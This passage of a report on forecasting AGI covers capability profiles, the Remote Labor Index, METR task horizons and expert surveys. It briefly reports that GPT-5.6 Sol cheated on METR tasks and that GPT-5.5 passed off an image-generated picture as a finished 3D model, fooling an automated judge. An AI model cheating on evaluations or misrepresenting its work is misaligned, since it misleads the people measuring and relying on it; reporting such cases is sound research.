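| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are more than a year old and don't measure the models of 2026, but they show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. It could not keep learning from experience as an employee does in the first months at a job.

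Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and this would limit it severely. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) turns this idea into a different way of combining the scores. With each ability *s* on a scale from 0 to 100, the total above is an ordinary average. A power mean replaces it with

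*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. The lower *p* is, the more a weak ability pulls the result down. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-5 scores about 49%, and as *p* approaches zero, its score falls to zero because it scores zero on one ability. Choosing *p* therefore means judging how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

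Developers rely heavily on such substitution. They give a model with no lasting memory a very long text to work from, and they connect a model with unreliable recall to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They think long texts are too costly and inefficient to replace memory in work that builds up over days or weeks. Over a shorter period, a good workaround can be very effective. On ARC-AGI-3, better handling of earlier reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 percentage points without any change to the model.

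Whether the workarounds should count depends partly on definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the ten-ability test does not state whether a system may depend on a person's prompts. It adds that the testers choose the weights, the treatment of memory and the rule for combining scores at their own discretion. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

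### Whole projects instead of separate skills

People usually pay for a finished piece of work rather than a single cognitive skill, and one missing skill can spoil the work. The Remote Labor Index directly tests whether AI agents can produce finished work that a client would accept. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had done them for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent received the same brief and files. Three human judges then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

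In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Across all agents, nearly half of the submissions were of poor quality and over a third were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 6.3%, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

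The Center for AI Safety contributed to Fable 5's score by improving the software around the models and giving Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual limit. More capable models have come out since July, so the best score is probably higher now. Even a perfect score would not show whether AI can do work in teams, work that requires talking to the client, or physical work.

### The arithmetic of reliability

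A system can be good at every step of a job and still usually fail at the whole. If all *n* steps of a job must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
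| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun has used this formula against language models, which produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a small chance of being wrong, a long answer will almost certainly contain a mistake. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them.

Correcting mistakes makes a long job much more likely to succeed. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong, but a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes and the system repeats the step each time. The risk of an uncorrected mistake falls to about 0.1% per step, and a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%. The Center for AI Safety used a similar method, in which a second AI reviewed each piece of freelance work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, which improved the results.

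A checker helps much less if it has the same weaknesses as the worker. When the Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. To discover that the bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, and AI systems are still poor at using such software.

Mistakes are also correlated. An agent that cannot use a certain program will fail every project that requires it but may do well on all the others. The Remote Labor Index results fit this pattern better than they fit a constant risk of failure at each step. Agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so the task horizon, which METR uses mainly for software work, is a poor guide to freelance work in general. The agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician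 can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some coding jobs that would take a person hours.

### Driverless cars and rare cases

Driving is a well-known case in which early success gave a misleading impression of how much work remained, because a car cannot undo a collision and try again. In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did about 98% of the steering while they worked the pedals. In 2004, no vehicle finished a driverless race across the Mojave Desert, but five did a year later.

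Mitchell collected several confident predictions about self-driving cars. In 2015 *The Guardian* told its readers that they would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020, and in 2016 *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year. None of these predictions came true. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, and driverless taxis still cover only some cities.

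Most of the remaining difficulty came from rare events, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Developers have few examples of each kind to learn from, but together these events are frequent. If there were a thousand kinds of hazard and a car met each once in a million miles, it would meet a hazard every thousand miles on average.

Rare failures are also slow to measure. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident from deaths alone that its cars were at least as safe, a company would have to run them for roughly 250 million miles without a death. A demonstration over a few thousand miles cannot provide such evidence. Self-driving taxi companies made the problem easier by keeping to areas mapped in detail and having staff available to advise a car that was stuck. These measures allow an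 earlier launch, but they also explain why a service in one city does not show that cars can drive themselves everywhere.

### The slowest necessary ability

If AGI requires a certain set of abilities, it arrives when the last of them does. Extending the trend in the average score will usually give a different date. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. A straight line through those totals reaches 100% around the start of 2029. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so a straight line through those scores never reaches 100%. Two points are too few for a serious forecast, but the example shows how much the date depends on which scores a forecaster extrapolates.

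Uncertainty about several abilities can also compound. Suppose five abilities are missing and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030. If they depend on unrelated discoveries, the chance that all five arrive by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a single advance would bring all of them, the chance is 80%. A forecaster who thinks more computing power will improve everything together should therefore expect AGI sooner than one who thinks memory, vision and physical skill need separate breakthroughs, even if they agree on the odds for each ability.

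Which abilities a system needs depends on the definition of AGI. Clumsy robots would delay AGI under the 2016 survey's definition, which covers every task that human workers do, but not under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out physical skills. Morris and colleagues require a given level of performance on most tasks, so a system could qualify despite a few serious weaknesses. An AI might also speed up AI research long before it could do everything else, which could bring the missing abilities sooner.

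Even when forecasters agree on which ability is slowest to develop, its past progress may not predict its future progress. In Playground's tests, robots made no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leading system's odds on those tasks rose 21-fold over the next three months.

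## How are the next few years forecast, and how accurate have those forecasts been?

Forecasts for the next few years mostly assume that recent trends will continue. A forecaster picks a measure of what AI can do, plots how it has changed and extends the line. This method, called trend extrapolation, doesn't require a definition of AGI or a theory of intelligence, but the measure must have room to rise. Most test scores stop at 100%, so they soon can't rise any further. METR's task horizon avoids this problem in principle, because there is always a longer task, and it is now one of the most closely watched measures in AI forecasting.

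### How METR measures the task horizon

The task horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time the task takes a human expert. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure in four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.
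2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check whether it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. For GPT-5, METR's readings in August 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Those two points give a *k* of about 0.8. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 89% of ten-minute tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks.

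The AI succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute, so even with a horizon of over two hours, it is still far from dependable. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need for a task, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. Their success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR wants tasks that people cannot easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

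### Working out a projection

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means that the horizon has doubled at fairly regular intervals. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, 13 months before the end of 2026. Its 50% time horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's episode *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would double 13/7, or about 1.86, times by the end of 2026, growing by a factor of 2^1.86, or about 3.6, to 17.5 hours.

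| Doubling time | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17.5 hours | 57 hours |
| 4 months | 46 hours | 368 hours |

The rows diverge quickly. By the end of 2027, they range from a week and a half of full-time work to about nine weeks.

Recent data favour the faster rate. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its set and removed flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised figures, the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and was now growing about tenfold a year, which means doubling about every 3.6 months.

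In the same analysis, growth was expected to slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward success. A company can multiply its spending on this training quickly while that spending is small. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of total computing power, spending on it can grow only about as fast as total computing power does.

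A forecaster also has to choose what kind of curve to extend. METR compared a straight line, an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve, which speeds up until it becomes infinite at a definite date. The exponential fitted best for models released up to March 2025. METR rejects a curve that levels off because growth has not yet slowed. The early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data are still consistent with a ceiling, however, so anyone who extends the trend assumes that there isn't one nearby.

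The researcher Ajeya Cotra made such a projection in January 2026 and reviewed it seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that growth had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 60% range from about 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The seven-month trend would have given about 6 hours at that point, and the four-month trend about 7.5.

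Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours, barely better than the older model, to 66 hours, which already exceeded her forecast for December.

### Are METR's tasks still hard enough?

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. A model's success or failure on a few tasks can therefore move its estimate by many hours.

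| Model | METR's reading published | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At the limit of the test | 3 h 6 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable figure | |

The last row has no figure because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

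METR's figures for how long tasks take human experts are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for this. A consistent error in these figures, as large as the typical difference between one expert and another, would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting the experts' failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time never shifted by more than 10%, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested. If it did, it underestimated how long those tasks would take a typical expert, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

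METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

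Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. But METR rated designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain hard to establish for work that can't be checked automatically.

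### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results whose quality is a matter of opinion. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, not with what someone who already knows the project could do. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different starting points.

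The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the difference is large enough to undermine the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. He updated the projection by converting scores on a general index of AI capability into task horizons. This gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

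Part of that difference comes from comparing each company's models with the best in the world. When Naam compared like with like, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, which are still very large. OpenAI also reported in November that its models did less well on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. But an 80% horizon is a harsh measure of everyday requests, because no AI can reach 80% at any task length if more than a fifth of the tasks that employees assign are impossible as stated. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less data, is far ahead of both companies.

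A constant gap between AI's performance on tests and on real work would delay useful AI without changing its rate of growth. With a four-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam claims that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem. The evidence is that OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than projected. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a lasting trend, but if the pattern continues, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to when AI can do ordinary jobs.

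### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters made many predictions for specific dates before the task horizon existed, and enough of those dates have passed to assess the forecasters' accuracy. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions with known answers.

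Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
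| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results if the results had been independent. But better language models raised all four, so the results were far from independent. The superforecasters' error was closer to one large mistake about how fast these models would improve than to four separate mistakes.

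Both experts and superforecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Their median forecasts for the cost of green hydrogen were $3.50 a kilogram and $4.50 a kilogram respectively, but the actual cost in 2024 was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups were far more accurate than members of the public. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change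 slowly. Their success does not show that extending trends would have predicted AI results in particular.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. They were mainly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was being prepared and answered.

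| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
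| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

This group forecast AI test scores well. Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Respondents expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because AI companies were competing for them and because test scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI agrees with both points but is still puzzled that scores did not rise further.

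The forecasts for the wider world were less accurate. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The starting figure was already out of date, but the forecast would have been too low even with a current one, because many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year and it grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents also overestimated public concern about technology, partly because some expected AI to disrupt the job market.

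Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, but OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents focused on whether AI could help an expert invent a new kind of threat. But the rating would also rise if AI substantially helped someone with basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that condition.

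Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their one-year forecasts as those who expected them later. One reason may be that people can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. A good one-year record is therefore weak evidence for a forecaster's AGI date. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was likewise almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk.

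### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. It began in mid-2025 and repeats some questions to track how views change. Panellists rated AI's expected impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then rated it again nine months later. The average rose by 0.20 levels among experts who answered both times and by 0.39 among superforecasters.

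In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% task horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured when the wave opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

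The panel's longer forecasts implied a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. The horizon would reach eight hours around October 2026 with a four-month doubling time, and by about February 2027 even at the old seven-month rate. METR's older tasks could not be used to check such a forecast reliably, but the public's forecast would be right only if the doubling time were several years.

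Todd (2026), who sits on the panel, gives other examples from it in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. His forecast for FrontierMath, higher than most, was 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for any group on the panel. AI reached 53% at the end of 2025.

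Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd may have overestimated, since his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year.

In early 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He attributes many of his errors to this choice. Cotra made a similar compromise a year later. This is sensible when it is unclear which trend will hold, but it produces forecasts that are too low if the faster trend continues.

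### The Millennium problem

Forecasters missed by far more in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. Todd reports that the researchers' median answer was about 2054.

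In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Todd writes only that AI "seems to have" solved it, because formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, AI did in less than two years what the median researcher had expected to take 30. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

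Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027, although he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel about mathematics tests. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. He also thought that having a new idea might be much harder than finding answers mathematicians already know, which is what FrontierMath requires. This doubt was reasonable, because high scores on earlier tests had often not carried over to harder work.

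Few people foresaw the result. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of rapid progress, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

Todd's miss could be bad luck, since outcomes with a 7% probability sometimes happen, but that explanation is less convincing because he also underestimated progress on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. The researchers' error is even harder to excuse because o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% in the month of their survey, which was already a sign of rapid change.

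Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check many answers and proofs. Developers cannot use this kind of training as easily in fields where success is slow to confirm or hard to define. The 2054 forecast therefore gives more reason to doubt long estimates for work that machines can check than for work such as choosing a research direction, where METR still finds models lagging.

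### How *AI 2027* has done so far

AI progress has also been slower than some forecasters expected. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with the scenario's many numerical predictions and concluded in February that it was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. They raised the figure to 75% in July, based on preliminary data, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

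Accuracy varied widely between individual predictions. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that value in October. AI also sped up software research less than predicted. But OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, well above the scenario's $38 billion for the largest AI company.

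Progress on the task horizon has been 0.66 times as fast as the scenario's original graph showed, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical run of the forecasting model that was supposed to produce the graph, progress has been 1.04 times as fast as predicted. The lower figure is the fairer grade for what readers saw, because they had only the graph at the time. One reader, commenting on tdo's post in August 2025, took the graph to mean an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. At the time of the comment, GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes, and the best reading was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

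Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 also came true. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that companies advertised agents as personal assistants but most people did not adopt them, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers. Overall, the scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but its errors were small compared with those of the superforecasters in 2022 or the researchers who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2054.

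### Forecasts that were too fast, and forecasts of little change

In early 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have brought the 50% task horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. The AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated that year's scores on SWE-bench Verified. In each case, forecasters expected heavy investment in reinforcement learning, or competition over a popular test, to produce faster progress than it did.

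Heads of AI companies have also tended to predict advances too early. Todd found that they were the main group to overestimate progress over the 18 months to October 2026, though only slightly. He estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months usually happened within six to 18 months. Dismissing their claims as advertising would have produced less accurate forecasts than allowing extra time.

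That rule covers a short period in which language models improved unusually fast. It would have failed badly for self-driving cars, as Elon Musk's 2019 promise of a million self-driving Teslas within a year shows. It also can't establish whether longer-range targets, such as OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028, will be met on time, because a leader whose forecasts for the next product are a few months too early could be years too early about something nobody has built.

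Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output and employment by 2026. In March 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". This was useful advice when test scores were rising rapidly, but it was also an easy forecast to get right, because economies change slowly and simply predicting no change would have been equally accurate. The result supports the view that AI becomes capable well before it transforms the economy, but it does not show that forecasters know how long the delay will be.

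### When forecasters mark their own work

In several of these reviews, forecasters graded their own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for example, wrote *AI 2027* and chose how to grade it. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58–66%, while individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They published all of these figures and emphasised the lower ones, but the choice of method changed the result by up to 26 percentage points.

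Todd reviews his own forecasts, and some of the earlier ones were informal remarks that he had to interpret after the fact. He says that three of his five formal LEAP forecasts fell within his stated range and two were much too low. Someone whose predictions of rapid progress had failed would have less reason to write such a review, and fewer people would share it. Cotra and Todd both criticise their own numbers, but they erred mainly by being too cautious, which is easy to admit for someone who had been warning that AI would advance quickly.

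The 2022 tournament is better evidence because the organisers fixed the questions and recorded everyone's answers in advance, including those of people who turned out badly wrong. But only a few of its scored questions were about AI, and those covered fields with popular tests, where developers were trying hard to improve.

The next batch of forecasts comes due in 2030. In one of them, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

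## When do experts expect AGI, and why do their dates differ by decades?

In 2026, people were quoting dates for AGI that ranged from 2027 to well past 2050, and the answer to a related survey question, about the automation of all work, fell in the 22nd century. These dates come from standing panels, forecasting websites, the heads of AI companies and surveys of thousands of AI researchers. A survey date depends on who answered, exactly what they were asked and how the organisers combined the replies.

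### How a survey produces a date

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. Grace explains the 2023 survey's method in a post titled *FAQ*. Her team wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be more likely to reply. The team also paid respondents. In all, 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those contacted.

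The organisers randomly assign each respondent one of two versions of the AGI question. In the version AI Impacts calls "fixed probabilities", the respondent names the years by which the chance of AGI will be 10%, 50% and 90%. In the "fixed years" version, the respondent receives three future dates and gives the probability of AGI by each.

The organisers then fit a curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with a long right tail. The probability density at *t* years from now is

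*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*)

where *k* sets the shape, *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k* makes the total probability 1. Adding up the density from now to year *t* gives *F*(*t*), the person's probability that the event will have happened by then. Finally, the organisers average everyone's probabilities for each year:

*F̄*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)) / *n*

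The headline date is the year in which *F̄* reaches 50%.

Averaging the curves can give a very different result from averaging the dates. Suppose three researchers have medians 10, 30 and 200 years away, and each has the simplest gamma curve, with *k* = 1. The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 31 years, while the three medians average 80 years. One extremely late forecast can push back the average date by any amount, but it can lower the average probability in any year by only a limited amount.

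Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment. The choice of curve matters most for people who give low probabilities. For example, a respondent might give a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 50. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 84 years, and a lognormal curve, another common choice, after about 94, although the respondent gave no probability for either date.

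A gamma curve also always reaches 100% in the end, so it cannot represent someone who thinks that AGI may never arrive.

### The surveys from 2012 to 2024

Early polls found little agreement. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of respondents thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report these figures in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

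The mean of the 50% dates was 2081 because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few chose very late ones. The mean excludes the 4% of respondents who ticked "never" for the 50% date. For the 90% date, 16.5% ticked "never".

AI Impacts used the same name for a harder target. Its high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) must do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey with almost identical questions and again surveyed authors at two large machine learning conferences. A 2019 survey of a similar group, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reworded some of the questions.

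| Survey | Respondents | Target | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | HLMI | About 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2019 | 296 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | HLMI | 2047 |

Matching a typical human in most professions (the first row) is much easier than beating human workers at everything (the second), so the twenty-year jump between them does not show that researchers lost confidence. The later rows are easier to compare. The date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences, which might account for part of the change. *Thousands of AI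 Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that the averaged forecast, with a median of 2047, still included a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

Grace's team surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The rest of the title, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that researchers' expectations had moved earlier again. In the same survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054.

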